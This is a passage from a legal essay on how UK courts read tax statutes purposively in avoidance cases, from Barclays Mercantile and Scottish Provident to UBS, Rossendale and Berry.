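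He used the same distinction to explain how a transaction can be genuine and still not count. "Something may be real for one purpose but not for another", he said. Each step in *Ramsay* was legally real, since the parties meant to do exactly what the documents provided, but the resulting loss was not "real" in the sense the capital gains legislation required.

This account of the two decisions is persuasive, but many lawyers took it for a new test, under which a court would decide a case by sorting each statutory word into one category or the other. A word's category could not be determined from the word alone. In *Westmoreland* "paid" had a juristic meaning, but in *DTE Financial Services Ltd v Wilson*, in the same year, the Court of Appeal gave "payment" a commercial one. The judges who heard *Barclays Mercantile* in the Court of Appeal both admitted that they found the distinction difficult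 to apply. Lord Millett, once the Revenue's counsel in *Ramsay*, complained of "arid debate" as lawyers tried to fit statutory language into the two categories. According to Freedman, Lord Hoffmann reportedly told a meeting in 2003 that, to his dismay, people had misread him as replacing one magic formula with another.

In *Barclays Mercantile*, the Lords, including Lord Hoffmann, withdrew the supposed test. They considered his remark a reasonable generalisation, even "something of a truism". But classifying every concept in advance as commercial or legal would be "the very negation of purposive construction", because a court would have its answer before studying the provision.

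### A pipeline under the Irish Sea

*Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson* (2004) concerned the allowance for business equipment in section 24(1) of the Capital Allowances Act 1990. Barclays Mercantile Business Finance (BMBF), the leasing company of the Barclays banking group, claimed the allowance on equipment that it leased to customers at correspondingly lower rents. BMBF kept ownership of the equipment as security in case customers defaulted.

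Bord Gáis Éireann, the Irish state gas company, built a pipeline from Moffat in Scotland to near Dublin between 1991 and 1993. On 31 December 1993 it sold most of the pipeline, with some compressors, to BMBF for about £91 million and took a lease back. According to the House of Lords opinion, the rent was about £6 million in 1996 and would rise by 5% a year until 2026. On those figures BMBF would collect more than £400 million in rent, all of it taxable. Bord Gáis sub-leased the pipeline to a British subsidiary, which agreed to pay the rent directly to BMBF.

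The dispute arose from the arrangements for securing the rent. Miller (2004), in *Please, Re-Lease Me …!*, describes how Bord Gáis deposited the £91 million, through a trust in Jersey, with Barclays' Isle of Man company, which deposited it with Barclays Bank, BMBF's parent. The income from the deposit covered the fees Bord Gáis owed its subsidiary for transporting gas, and the subsidiary used those fees to pay the rent. Bord Gáis received any remaining income in cash. The £91 million had thus returned to the Barclays group as a deposit, and BMBF ran almost no risk of going unpaid.

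The Revenue argued that the £91 million brought Bord Gáis no commercial benefit, because the company had control of it for "perhaps a millisecond" at most. It put its case in three ways:

- BMBF had not really incurred any expenditure, because the money had gone round in a circle.
- If it had, the expenditure was not on the pipeline.
- If the expenditure was on the pipeline, it was not wholly and exclusively for BMBF's leasing trade.

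According to Financial Instruments Tax and Accounting Review's *Stop Press*, the Revenue's more general claim behind these arguments was that a court applying words with a commercial meaning had to assume an overarching commercial rationale, which could change how the transaction was treated for tax. If the courts had agreed, a business purpose would have become an unwritten condition of many reliefs.

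The Special Commissioners accepted the second argument. They found that the parties had designed the sale, lease and deposit as a composite whole, and that a commercial finance lease gives the customer the use of the sale money. In the High Court, Mr Justice Park agreed. He held that BMBF had really spent its money on "a complex network of agreements". He was not prepared to hold that it had spent nothing, since it had made the payments and the deal had first been planned with another bank, Abbey National, as the buyer. He also thought the transaction failed the third condition because its tax elements dominated it.

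Mr Justice Park also read the Act purposively. He thought that Parliament had allowed leasing companies to claim capital allowances so that their customers could obtain finance on good terms and develop their businesses. According to Taxation (2003), he accepted that lessors in ordinary finance leasing make their margin from these allowances and that people do not generally regard this as avoidance. Bord Gáis, however, had the same pipeline as before and no extra money to use.

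### Why BMBF won

The Court of Appeal reversed him in December 2002. Lord Justice Peter Gibson found nothing in section 24 that required the customer to receive up-front finance. He also thought the Special Commissioners had misunderstood the evidence, which was that the parties had dealt on ordinary commercial terms. BMBF had bought an unproven pipeline and let it for an unusually long time, with a newly formed company paying the rent. Lord Justice Carnwath added that all finance leasing depends on the lessor's allowances, so their importance to this deal could hardly count against it.

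In November 2004 the House of Lords unanimously upheld that result in a single opinion to which all five judges contributed. They started with the purpose of the allowance. A business must eventually replace its machinery, so its accounts deduct an amount each year for depreciation. Tax law disallows that deduction and gives the writing-down allowance in section 24(1) instead. The trader who needs the allowance is therefore the one whose own capital is wearing out. After the sale this was BMBF, which owned the pipeline and used it in its leasing trade.

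According to the summary in *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson (HM Inspector of Taxes)*, the Lords held that for a finance lease the statutory requirements were "concerned entirely with the acts and purposes of the lessor". BMBF had spent £91 million, owned the pipeline as a result, and had bought it for its trade. What Bord Gáis did with the price afterwards did not affect any of these points, so the circular flow of money was irrelevant to whether BMBF met the Act's requirements.

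The Lords' account of the purpose seems better founded than Mr Justice Park's. Section 24(1) applied to anyone carrying on a trade, including a baker buying an oven, so it is hard to see its purpose as providing finance for the customers of leasing companies. Even so, the Special Commissioners had a point in saying that the British Exchequer was in effect funding cheaper rent for Bord Gáis. If that was a defect, it lay in the policy of giving the allowance to the legal owner, which Parliament was free to change. In 2006 Parliament amended the rules so that some lessees under long finance leases could claim the allowance.

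The same purpose can defeat a claim. In *The Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Altrad Services Limited* (Court of Appeal, 2024), two companies sold a bank equipment they were already using, such as scaffolding and dairy machinery, leased it back at once and bought it again three or four weeks later, at no cost beyond fees and expenses. They then claimed that the repurchase was new expenditure. The tribunal that first heard the case began with the Lords' statement that the allowance is a substitute for depreciation. It held that the companies had never "ceased to own" the equipment within the meaning of the Act, and the Court of Appeal agreed. Unlike BMBF, which had acquired a wasting asset for decades, these companies ended up with the equipment they had started with and a larger amount to deduct.

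A rule against avoidance can only help the tax authority, because courts use it to remove an advantage that a taxpayer would otherwise have. Purposive construction can help either side, because it may widen or narrow what a provision covers. It helped BMBF in *Barclays Mercantile* because the purpose of the allowance was fulfilled. The Lords found for the Revenue in *Scottish Provident* on the same day, according to Taxation (2004). According to Mondaq's *Defeased Leases*, the outcome in *Barclays Mercantile* was a relief to finance lessors, since many existing leases had similar security arrangements.

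### The two-part test

The *Barclays Mercantile* opinion reduces the Ramsay approach to a procedure with two parts:

1. **Construe the provision.** The court works out, from the words, their context and their purpose, what kind of transaction the provision was meant to cover.
2. **Compare the transaction with it.** The court describes what actually happened, taking several steps together if the parties intended them to operate together, and decides whether this "answered to the statutory description".

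A court cannot tell which facts matter until it knows what the provision is about. For example, a later step that restores the money is crucial to whether there has been a "loss", but the seller's choice of bank account does not affect who owns a pipeline.

A year earlier, Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal had put the same idea into one sentence in *Collector of Stamp Revenue v Arrowtown Assets Ltd* (2003), a stamp duty case. *Hong Kong court decision in Arrowtown* (VanderWolk, 2004) explains that the court disregarded shares that a company had issued to avoid tax. Mr Justice Ribeiro wrote that the ultimate question was whether the provisions, "construed purposively, were intended to apply to the transaction, viewed realistically". In his view, Lord Brightman's conditions described a result of ordinary purposive construction rather than a principle of construction. Courts often reach that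 result when they find that the provision takes no account of a step with no commercial purpose. He thought it quite likely, though not inevitable, where a scheme contains such steps.

The earlier decisions can all be restated in these terms.

| Case | What the provision covered | What happened | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ramsay* | A loss that leaves the owner worse off | A planned gain cancelled the loss | Revenue |
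| *Furniss* | A disposal of shares to a buyer | The Dawsons sold to Wood Bastow by way of Greenjacket | Revenue |
| *McGuckian* | Income of a person overseas | The trustee received 99% of a dividend as a sale price | Revenue |
| *Westmoreland* | Payment of interest that a company owes | The company discharged the interest with money from its lender | Taxpayer |
| *Barclays Mercantile* | A trader's spending on plant that it then owns | BMBF bought a pipeline and leased it to the seller | Taxpayer |

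### Business purpose after 2004

Under Lord Brightman's conditions, a court could delete a preordained step if and only if it had no business purpose. The lack of a business purpose is now neither necessary nor sufficient. *Westmoreland* shows that a payment with no purpose except tax can still count. A planner also can no longer protect a scheme merely by giving each step some commercial justification, since a court may look at the steps together if the provision applies to their combined result. Lord Nicholls said in *Westmoreland* that it would be wrong to limit the cases in which the approach might help.

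The taxpayer's purpose still matters where a provision makes it relevant, and some provisions do so expressly. Section 24(1) required spending "wholly and exclusively for the purposes of the trade", so a court had to consider why BMBF bought the pipeline. Section 478, the provision in *McGuckian*, contained a defence for people whose transactions did not have tax avoidance as an objective. In other provisions the requirement is implicit, as with "loss" in *Ramsay*. The bakery that registered its unemployed recruits on Friday would now keep its relief, unless the court had reason to think that Parliament cared why they registered.

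Freedman finds that many later judgments still rely on preordained steps and circular payments, even though the Lords had denied that these were tests. She also thinks that practitioners and some judges have turned Mr Justice Ribeiro's sentence into another formula. Tax Journal also notes that judgments in avoidance cases often quote it. Freedman thinks some courts have taken the word "realistically" as permission to go beyond ordinary purposive construction.

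### How far this answers the charge of legislating

In *Craven v White*, Lord Oliver insisted that a court may deny a transaction its tax consequences only if the statute, properly read, does not attach them to it. *Barclays Mercantile* in effect adopts his position. A judge who finds against a taxpayer must now point to a provision and explain why the transaction falls inside a charge or outside a relief. This requirement constrained the Revenue, which could find nothing in section 24(1) about what a lessee does with its money. Judges work under the same constraint in other areas of law, where few people accuse them of legislating when they consider a statute's purpose.

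The answer is less convincing as history. The Lords blamed the confusion partly on tax lawyers, saying in a passage that *UBS Ag and Another v Revenue and Customs* (2016) repeats that the novelty of ordinary statutory construction had led tax lawyers to treat *Ramsay* as "a new jurisprudence governed by special rules of its own". But a Law Lord had laid down the two conditions, and another had applied them as late as 1997. Lord Hoffmann was franker in a 2005 article, where he wrote that the House had needed "to rewrite history" in a way that some found disingenuous. He accepted that "a sleight of hand" had covered its "retreat to constitutional propriety".

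*Furniss* is still hard to explain as ordinary statutory interpretation. In *Westmoreland*, Lord Nicholls treated it as a decision that, within the meaning of the Finance Act 1965, the Dawsons had disposed of their shares to Wood Bastow and not to Greenjacket. But the new approach also requires a reason why an exchange that met the terms of the relief for share exchanges fell outside its purpose, and he did not give one.

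Judges' discretion has also shifted to deciding what a provision's purpose is. Freedman distinguishes a narrow form of purposive interpretation, in which a court combines steps only if the provision's wording and context permit it, from a wide form, in which the court combines them because it can and then applies the Act to the result. The Lords' test supports the narrow form, but its wording does not stop a judge from using the wide one. According to *RBC from the island of literal interpretation to the continental shelf*, the Supreme Court divided in *Royal Bank of Canada* over when and how the approach applies. Even judges who agree on the method can reach opposite results. Mr Justice Park and the Law Lords did so over the pipeline because section 24(1) did not state what the allowance was for and they had to infer it.

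## How courts find the purpose of a tax provision: UBS and Rossendale

Parliament seldom states the purpose of a tax provision in the Act, so a court must work out that purpose before it can read the provision purposively. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, argues that courts may rely on a purpose only if they can explain, on objective grounds, how they identified it.

### Where courts look

Courts look first at the words of a provision, because Members of Parliament vote on those words. But ordinary words have several shades of meaning. Lord Sales gives the example of *Cream Holdings v Banerjee* (2005), about court orders that stop a newspaper from publishing a story before a trial. The Human Rights Act 1998 allows such an order only if the applicant is "likely" to win. "Likely" can mean anything from "may well" to "more likely than not". Under the existing test for similar orders, an applicant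 had to show only that there was a serious question to try. While the bill was before Parliament, there was concern that this test would make newspapers too easy to silence. The House of Lords concluded that the new provision must require more than the old test.

After the provision itself, courts look at the rest of the Act and at earlier Acts on the same subject. They then turn to documents that show the problem Parliament was trying to solve, traditionally called the mischief. Explanatory notes are useful because the government publishes them with a bill, so members can read them before they vote. White Papers, in which governments announce their plans, can also help. So can reports from law reform bodies, but only if Parliament was putting them into effect. Courts will not look at officials' confidential notes to ministers, since the public cannot see them. Courts cannot use any of this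 material to override clear words.

Speeches in Parliament are the most contentious evidence. Since *Pepper v Hart* (1993), a court may use a speech only if the legislation is ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurdity; the speaker was a minister or the bill's promoter; and the statement clearly shows what the legislation means.

### Bonuses paid in shares

In *UBS AG v Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs*, Lord Reed (2016) wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court about two schemes for paying bankers' bonuses free of income tax. Most of the bankers would have kept about 59% of a cash bonus after income tax and national insurance, the UK's social security contribution. A bonus in ordinary shares would have been no better, because employees normally pay income tax on the value of the shares.

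Chapter 2 of Part 7 of the Income Tax (Earnings and Pensions) Act 2003 had different rules for "restricted securities". Under section 423, shares were restricted if "any contract, agreement, arrangement or condition" might force the employee to give them up for less than their market value, and this risk made them worth less. Section 425 exempted the employee from income tax on receiving such shares if the restriction would end within five years. Tax usually fell due when the restriction ended, but section 429 exempted the employee from that tax too if the restriction affected a whole class of shares and either employees controlled the company through those shares or unrelated people held most of them. An employee who qualified for both exemptions paid no income tax on the award.

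UBS set out to satisfy both. On 28 January 2004 it paid £91.88 million for shares in ESIP Ltd, a Jersey company formed a few days earlier, and the next day it awarded almost all of them to 426 employees in place of their bonuses. Under the terms of the shares, the employees had to sell them to a UBS trust for 90% of their market value if the FTSE 100, the main index of London share prices, closed more than 6.5% above its 28 January level on any day in the next three weeks. The chance of such a rise was between 6% and 12%.

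Even then, the employees stood to lose little. ESIP spent about 3% of its money on options that would pay out if the index rose that far, lifting the value of the shares by about 10%. An employee who had to sell at 90% of this higher value would receive 99.2% of what the shares would otherwise have been worth. The planners first meant to cover the loss completely, but somebody decided that "a deliberate near miss was better than an exact hit". The condition gave a banker with a £100,000 bonus roughly a one-in-ten chance of losing £800, in a scheme meant to avoid a tax bill of £41,000.

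The index stayed below the trigger, and the condition lapsed on 19 February. ESIP then bought shares in UBS. Employees could first exchange their ESIP shares for cash on 22 March, and that day they cashed in about half of them at £977.50 each. Other employees held theirs until 2006, when any UK capital gains tax would be only 10%.

Deutsche Bank bought a similar scheme from the accountants Deloitte. It put £91.3 million into a Cayman Islands company called Dark Blue Investments Ltd, for about 300 employees. The employees would forfeit their shares if they resigned or lost their jobs for misconduct within about eight weeks, but none did.

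### How the lower courts divided

The First-tier Tribunal found for HMRC in both cases. It held that Chapter 2 dealt with a real, practical problem and did not extend to a contrived way of paying cash bonuses, so the employees owed tax as if they had received cash. In UBS's case it also relied on section 423, which compares what an employee would get in a forced sale with the market value the shares would have if there were no provision for one. Nobody would have bought the options without a forced sale, so the tribunal left both the forced sale and the options out of the market value. On that basis the employees stood to lose almost nothing, and their shares were not restricted.

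The Upper Tribunal read the section more literally. It ignored the forced sale, as the section required, but kept the options, which the section did not mention. The market value then included the payout from the options, and an employee would receive only 90% of that value. The tribunal also saw no coherent way to equate the money UBS had paid in with the money employees took out, because the amount they took out depended on the UBS share price. UBS therefore won. Deutsche Bank lost, but only because the tribunal found that the bank controlled Dark Blue in practice, which ruled out the exemption in section 429.

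In 2014 the Court of Appeal reversed the finding about control, so both banks won. HMRC had added a narrower argument, which accepted that the employees had received shares but denied that the shares were restricted. Lord Justice Rimer asked where Chapter 2 contained a rule that excluded a condition because of its tax motive. He was also struck that none of the barristers could explain why section 429 existed.

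| Court | UBS | Deutsche Bank |
|---|---|---|
| First-tier Tribunal | HMRC won; bonuses taxed as cash | HMRC won; bonuses taxed as cash |
| Upper Tribunal | UBS won | HMRC won, because the bank controlled Dark Blue |
| Court of Appeal | UBS won | Deutsche Bank won |
| Supreme Court | HMRC won; bonuses taxed as shares | HMRC won; bonuses taxed as shares |

### Lord Reed's inference

Lord Reed began by interpreting Chapter 2 rather than by addressing HMRC's broad and narrow arguments about the schemes. He therefore had to explain why Parliament enacted the exemption in section 425.

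In *Abbott v Philbin* (1961), the House of Lords held that an employee who receives a share option must pay tax on its value at that point, not on what he eventually makes from it. This rule works badly when the value of a reward depends on future events. Suppose a company gives a manager shares that she will lose if she misses a sales target. Their value on the day she gets them is hard to estimate, so the tax may prove far too high or far too low.

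For years the Revenue assumed that no tax was due when employees received forfeitable shares, and from 1972 an Act taxed such shares when the restriction ended. By 1998 lawyers had advised the Revenue that the *Abbott* rule did apply. Parliament responded by ending the tax on receipt for most of these shares and taxing them when the risk of forfeiture ended or, if earlier, when the employee sold them. According to the explanatory notes and a Budget press release, the later date was fairer because the shares were then easier to value and often to sell, and planners might otherwise exploit the new understanding of the law. In 2003 Parliament replaced these rules with a more complex version, as part of changes meant "to close loopholes, prevent avoidance and deal with other anomalies".

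Lord Reed reasoned from this history that Parliament could hardly have meant a chapter designed partly to prevent avoidance to cover schemes built solely to exploit it. Parliament also had no rational reason to encourage share awards whose only purpose was to obtain the exemption. Section 425 dealt with the difficulty of valuing shares to which a business had attached a condition for commercial reasons, and he saw nothing in the background to suggest that Parliament also had in mind conditions unconnected with business. He therefore read "provision" in section 423, the word for the terms that make shares restricted, as "limited to provision having a business or commercial purpose".

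The specific argument is much stronger. It rests on a problem that the exemption solved and that UBS's employees did not have, because the condition could not change what they received by as much as 1%. The general argument would apply to almost any relief in an Act that also contains anti-avoidance rules, and on its own it would turn purposive construction back into a rule against avoidance.

The banks had a good reply to such inferences. Part 7 was long and detailed, and four of its other chapters dealt expressly with particular kinds of avoidance, but not with this one. Parliament seemed to have already written down every exclusion it wanted. The nearest of those chapters taxed employees on shares whose value had been artificially reduced by 10% or more, but made an exception for restricted securities that qualified under section 425. The banks argued that Parliament must therefore have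 expected tax planning to affect the value of some restricted securities.

Lord Reed agreed that it could, but thought this was a different question. A company might artificially depress its share price to save tax, then give its staff shares with genuine performance targets. Those shares would be restricted because of the targets, but it did not follow that a condition invented to save tax could by itself make shares restricted.

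He also explained the purpose of section 429, which mattered because it is hard to infer a rational purpose for one exemption if the exemption next to it has none. Parliament might well want to encourage staff to own shares in companies that employees control. Where outsiders hold most of a class of shares, they profit as much as the employees when the restriction ends, so the gain has little to do with anyone's job. In 2005 Parliament amended section 429 to exclude avoidance schemes. This might suggest that the original wording had exempted such schemes, but Parliament may just have been cautious, and the amendment did not change section 425.

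On this reading, both schemes failed. UBS's condition depended on how the FTSE 100 moved over three weeks, which had no bearing on what the bank wanted from its staff. Deutsche Bank's condition was about employees leaving their jobs. Such conditions often serve an employer's interests, but this one lasted only eight weeks, and each employee could largely control whether it took effect.

### Why HMRC could tax the shares but not cash

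HMRC still wanted the Supreme Court to follow the First-tier Tribunal and treat the shares as a mere mechanism for delivering cash. Lord Reed refused because the employees had received shares, and nobody knew at that point how much cash the shares would produce. By the time UBS's staff could redeem their ESIP shares, ESIP had invested in UBS shares, while Dark Blue held low-risk investments. Lord Reed accepted that the word "money" might, in another case, cover a disguised method of paying cash. But Chapter 2 plainly counted some instruments redeemable for cash as securities, so the right to redeem was not enough to make the shares money.

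Once the shares were no longer restricted securities, the ordinary rule in *Abbott v Philbin* applied, and the employees owed income tax on what the shares were worth when they received them. The artificial condition had made the shares slightly less valuable that day, and the options had presumably made them slightly more valuable. HMRC asked the court to ignore the condition here too, but that would have taxed the employees on more than they had received. Because this rule taxes the true value of a benefit, the condition counted, even though it did not count under section 423, whose purpose it did not serve. HMRC probably lost little money, since the condition reduced the shares' value only slightly.

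### Empty buildings and shell companies

In 2021 the Supreme Court applied the same method to business rates, a tax on non-domestic property that goes to local councils. Rossendale and Wigan councils were suing the owners of empty commercial buildings for unpaid rates, in test cases for 55 similar disputes, according to the court's official summary of the judgment, *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd and others v Rossendale Borough Council and another* (2021). The amounts ranged from a few thousand pounds to millions.

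Under the Local Government Finance Act 1988, the "owner" of an empty building pays the rates, and the owner is "the person entitled to possession of it". In property law, the settled meaning of this phrase is the person with the immediate legal right to occupy the building or put somebody else into it. A landlord who grants a lease ordinarily gives that right to the tenant.

The landlords had granted short leases to companies with no assets or business, which could not pay the rates and were never meant to. In one version, the company was then dissolved, and the lease and the liability passed to the Crown, on the assumption that the council would take a long time to find out. In the other, the company went into voluntary liquidation, because the regulations exempted owners that were being wound up, and the liquidation was prolonged for as long as possible. A landlord that found a real tenant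 could promptly end the lease. The leases were not shams, and both the High Court and the Court of Appeal rejected the councils' argument from *Ramsay*.

In the Supreme Court's judgment, quoted at length by the barrister Simon Hill in *Business Rates* (2021), Lord Briggs and Lord Leggatt found more direct evidence of purpose than Lord Reed had. A White Paper of February 1966, published before Parliament first imposed rates on empty property, called it "an affront to all right-thinking people" that buildings should stand empty for long periods while space was scarce. In 1985 a Court of Appeal judge said that Parliament wanted to stop owners leaving premises empty for their own convenience and financial advantage. When the House of Lords considered the 1988 bill, a minister said its purpose was partly to pay for services such as police and fire, and partly to encourage owners to bring buildings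 back into use.

The exemptions also fitted this purpose, because each covers owners who either cannot bring the building back into use or have a reasonable excuse for not doing so. An owner pays nothing if the law forbids anyone to occupy the building, if the building is listed for preservation, or if it has been empty only briefly. Liquidators and executors are exempt because they have other duties that may conflict with finding an occupier quickly.

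An incentive to fill a building works only on somebody who can decide to fill it. Lord Briggs and Lord Leggatt therefore read "entitled to possession" as a "real and practical entitlement", which includes the ability to occupy the building or let somebody else do so. The person with this entitlement is ordinarily the one entitled to possession under property law. But the shell companies could do nothing with their rights, and the landlords had kept control throughout. The judges examined the leases and found that, although valid, they had not transferred the entitlement from the landlords to the shell companies for the purposes of the 1988 Act.

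The landlords' motive for granting the leases did not decide *Rossendale*. The judges said it would have been irrelevant if the leases had really moved the liability. In *UBS*, the reason for the condition did matter, but only because of how Lord Reed had interpreted "provision". The *Rossendale* judges also said that a subsidiary would not stop being the owner of a building it rented from its parent merely because the parent's board made the subsidiary's decisions. This is hard to reconcile with a test that depends on practical control, and the judges accepted that other facts might require them to adjust the test.

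The UK Supreme Court decided the case at an early stage of the litigation, on assumed facts, and held only that the councils had a case fit for trial. It rejected their alternative argument that a court should disregard the shell companies' separate legal existence. Rates accrue day by day, so granting a lease did not evade a debt that the landlord already owed.

HMRC took no part in the case, which Tax Journal's *Ramsay applied in Hurstwood Properties* called "an interesting change". The provision was also unusual because it taxed people for being owners, whereas most of the leading cases concern transactions. The judges held that the Ramsay approach applied just as well.

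### Parliament's purpose or the judge's

In both cases the Supreme Court read a limit into words that, taken literally, had none. This invites Scalia's objection that judges can choose whichever purpose supports the result they want. William Eskridge, another American jurist whom Lord Sales quotes, warns that purposes are too easy to find. A statute can have many, some conflicting and some so general that they would support several readings.

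One safeguard is to use evidence that existed before the dispute. The 1966 White Paper was decades older than the landlords' schemes, so it was not written to defeat them. Another is to compare the proposed purpose with the rest of the Act. The wish to fill empty buildings explains the Act's exemptions better than a wish only to make owners pay for police and fire services. Listed buildings need those services too, so Parliament would have had little reason to exempt them if payment had been its only aim.

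The words must also be able to bear the meaning that the purpose suggests. In *HFFX*, a 2026 case about partnership profits, the Supreme Court rejected HMRC's reading as "untethered from the language used by Parliament", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. "Entitled" can easily refer to a practical entitlement, and the House of Lords had already read "entitlement" that way in *Scottish Provident*. *UBS* is harder because section 423 referred to "any" condition. Parliament might have chosen this wide wording so that employers and staff could tell from the documents how an award would be taxed. Lord Reed's reading seems right to me only because the history shows what problem the exemption was meant to address; the text alone would not support it.

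The landlords in *Rossendale* also argued that a test of practical entitlement would make the law uncertain, because nobody could apply it with confidence. Lord Briggs and Lord Leggatt answered, in a passage that Hill reproduces, that the value of certainty does not require courts to guarantee the success of transactions whose only aim is to avoid a liability that the legislation is meant to impose. A court can use this answer only after it has established from other evidence what liability the legislation is meant to impose, so the answer cannot help to prove the legislation's purpose.

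Courts have also become stricter about what they admit as evidence. In *Darwall v Dartmoor National Park Authority* (2025), a dispute over whether the public may camp on Dartmoor, the Supreme Court refused to consider parliamentary debates because the Act was not ambiguous or obscure. According to Lord Sales, the court also refused to admit them merely to show the mischief the Act was meant to remedy. A court that followed this ruling might exclude the minister's statement on which the *Rossendale* judges relied, but the White Paper and the exemptions would still support their conclusion.

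Where a statute has several purposes, a court may have to decide which of them governs the provision in dispute. Part 7 was meant both to encourage employees to own shares in the companies they work for and to prevent avoidance. ESIP invested in UBS shares, and the bankers who kept their ESIP shares until 2006 gained from the rise in UBS's share price, so UBS could have claimed to serve the first aim. But the exemption in section 425 depended on the condition attached to the shares, and a forced sale triggered by the FTSE 100 did nothing to give the bankers a stake in UBS.

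## How courts take a realistic view of the facts

Once a court has worked out what a provision covers, it must decide whether the taxpayer's transaction fits. The documents in an avoidance case are usually complete and the parties seldom dispute their contents, so they argue about how to describe the transaction. One accurate description of what W T Ramsay Ltd did is that it sold shares for much less than it had paid for them, which suggests a loss. Another is that it went through a fortnight of transactions that left it almost exactly where it began.

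In a passage from *UBS* that the Court of Appeal quoted in *Watts*, Lord Reed acknowledged that a call for realism can sound empty, since no court sets out to be unrealistic. Realism requires courts to focus on the facts that matter under the provision. In *Ramsay* these were the combined results of all the steps, and in *Westmoreland* only the payment of interest.

He also distinguished this exercise from looking for a sham. A court taking a realistic view accepts that the documents bind the parties, then considers whether the provision is about their legal effect. The leases in *Rossendale*, for example, were genuine but did not transfer the kind of entitlement that mattered for rates.

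### Which steps belong together

Mr Justice Lewison (2011), in *Andrew Berry v HM Revenue and Customs*, summarised the rules from thirty years of cases. He kept Lord Wilberforce's test, under which a series of steps is a composite transaction if there is either a legal obligation to complete every step or a practically certain expectation that every step will be completed. Planners can easily avoid creating a legal obligation, so most disputes are about expectation.

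The best evidence of what the parties expected often comes from the people who sold the scheme. In *Altrad*, a paper by the accountants KPMG set out every step months before anyone signed anything. Altrad's existing lender had also required it to reserve the money from selling its equipment to buy the same equipment back. In *Schofield v HMRC*, a taxpayer entered into four options over government bonds on one day in 2003. According to vLex, the tribunal found that the steps were "cut and dried" from the outset.

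The law on how firm the expectation must be is less settled than Mr Justice Lewison's summary suggests. The majority in *Craven v White* required near certainty. In *Rossendale*, Lord Briggs and Lord Leggatt said it is enough that the parties planned the later steps when they took the first and that those steps did happen, even if they were not bound to. That is closer to Lord Goff's dissent in *Craven* than to the majority. The Whites might still win, because they had no settled plan to sell to Oriel when they exchanged their shares. But an owner who transfers shares to a holding company and then sells them at an auction planned from the start looks more likely to lose than in 1988, at least if the provision is concerned with the combined result.

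The steps of a scheme can form a single planned series even if the taxpayer has a right to pull out. The barrister George Bretten describes a scheme in which the taxpayer could end the arrangement by redeeming some loan notes during the first 14 days. The tribunal accepted that he had a real choice but saw no real likelihood that he would use it. It held that even if he had been likely to do so, the steps would still have been a planned series, and the right merely gave him a chance to change his mind. This seems correct, since people can abandon almost any plan halfway through.

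### Scottish Provident and the risk left in on purpose

The Scottish Provident Institution, a life insurer, expected a change in how options over gilts (UK government bonds) were taxed. Under the old rules, a company paid no tax on what it earned by selling such an option, but after the change its profits would be taxable and its losses deductible. A company could therefore gain by receiving money before the change and paying it back afterwards.

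Scottish Provident sold Citibank a call option, giving it the right to buy gilts at a fixed "strike price" of 70, and bought from Citibank a call option over the same gilts at 90. Taxation's *Tax avoidance* (2004) illustrates the scheme with £100 million of gilts trading at 100. The right to buy them for £70 million was worth about £30 million, and the right to buy them for £90 million about £10 million, so Citibank paid Scottish Provident the £20 million difference. After the change in the law, both sides would exercise their options and the £20 million would go back to Citibank. Scottish Provident would have received £20 million tax-free and made a deductible loss of £20 million.

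The two payments matched only if gilts stayed at 90 or above, because below that price Scottish Provident would have had no reason to exercise its own option.

| Scottish Provident's position | Gilts worth £100m | Gilts fall to £85m |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in option prices, received before the change | +£20m | +£20m |
| Citibank buys at £70m | −£30m | −£15m |
| Scottish Provident buys at £90m | +£10m | not exercised |
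| Overall | £0 | +£5m |

In the second case Citibank would have lost £5 million. The parties had chosen a strike price of 90 to create this possibility, so that they could argue that the options might not cancel out. The Special Commissioners found that this possibility was remote but real.

The Court of Session found for Scottish Provident in *Commissioners of Inland Revenue v The Scottish Provident Institution* (2003). Mr Justice Lewison explains that the court relied on the statutory definition of a loss, which compared two amounts for each contract separately. The definition did not take account of a profit on one option that cancelled the loss on another.

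The House of Lords reversed this decision in November 2004 without ruling on that argument, because another condition had to be met first. Scottish Provident could claim a loss only on a "qualifying contract", so the narrow question, according to TaxationWeb's *What is avoidance*, was whether Citibank's option entitled it to gilts. In law it did, but Scottish Provident could exercise its own option at the same times. If Citibank called for the gilts at 70, Scottish Provident could immediately call for them back at 90, leaving Citibank with £20 million and no gilts. The Lords held that an option cancelled out in this way did not give the practical entitlement that the Act required.

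To reach that conclusion, the Lords had to consider the two options together and disregard the risk, which they called a "commercially irrelevant contingency" in *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Scottish Provident Institution* (2004). A court should consider a scheme as the parties intended it to operate, ignoring the possibility that it will not work as planned. Otherwise, the Lords said, planners could destroy the value of the Ramsay principle by deliberately including an acceptable risk.

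That reason alone sounds like a policy against avoidance, and the facts provide a better one. Two companies arranged to pass £20 million from one to the other and back, and this is still a fair description of what they did even though there was a small chance that some of the money would not come back. The answer would be different for a dealer that sold one option and bought another to bet on gilt prices, since taking the risk would then be the purpose of the transaction.

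The same five judges decided *Barclays Mercantile* for the taxpayer on the same day as *Scottish Provident*. VanderWolk (2005), in *United Kingdom: the House of Lords and tax avoidance*, calls the difference in how they applied the law to the facts extraordinary. The two provisions explain much of that difference. Section 24(1) concerned what BMBF spent and owned, and BMBF still owned the pipeline whatever happened to the price afterwards. In *Scottish Provident*, the second option took away the gilts to which the first was supposed to entitle Citibank.

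### A seven per cent chance

Planners had meanwhile made the small risk a standard part of their schemes. The scheme in *Berry* used gilt strips, which are the interest and capital payments of a government bond, traded separately. In December 2003 Mr Berry agreed to buy strips for about £6.5 million. He also received £390,000 for granting the seller an option to buy them back for £390,000 less. He claimed the difference between the two prices as a loss, without counting the £390,000 he received for the option.

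According to vLex, the product appeared to rely on the Court of Session's decision in *Scottish Provident*, and its designers added a risk to protect it against *Ramsay*. The promoter, Abacus, told customers there had to be a real possibility that the strip price would fall so far that nobody would exercise the option. On counsel's advice, it put the minimum probability at 7%.

There was a 7% chance that the scheme would fail to produce a tax loss, but Mr Berry would not have lost money if this had happened. His contract allowed him to abandon the purchase for a payment roughly equal to the £390,000 he had already received, and Abacus offered to let disappointed customers try again without a further fee of its own. The First-tier Tribunal called the risk a façade. Mr Justice Lewison agreed that the tribunal could disregard it and described the option money as "no more than a refundable deposit".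 UBS's FTSE 100 condition was a similar device, although Lord Reed dealt with it by interpreting the word "provision".

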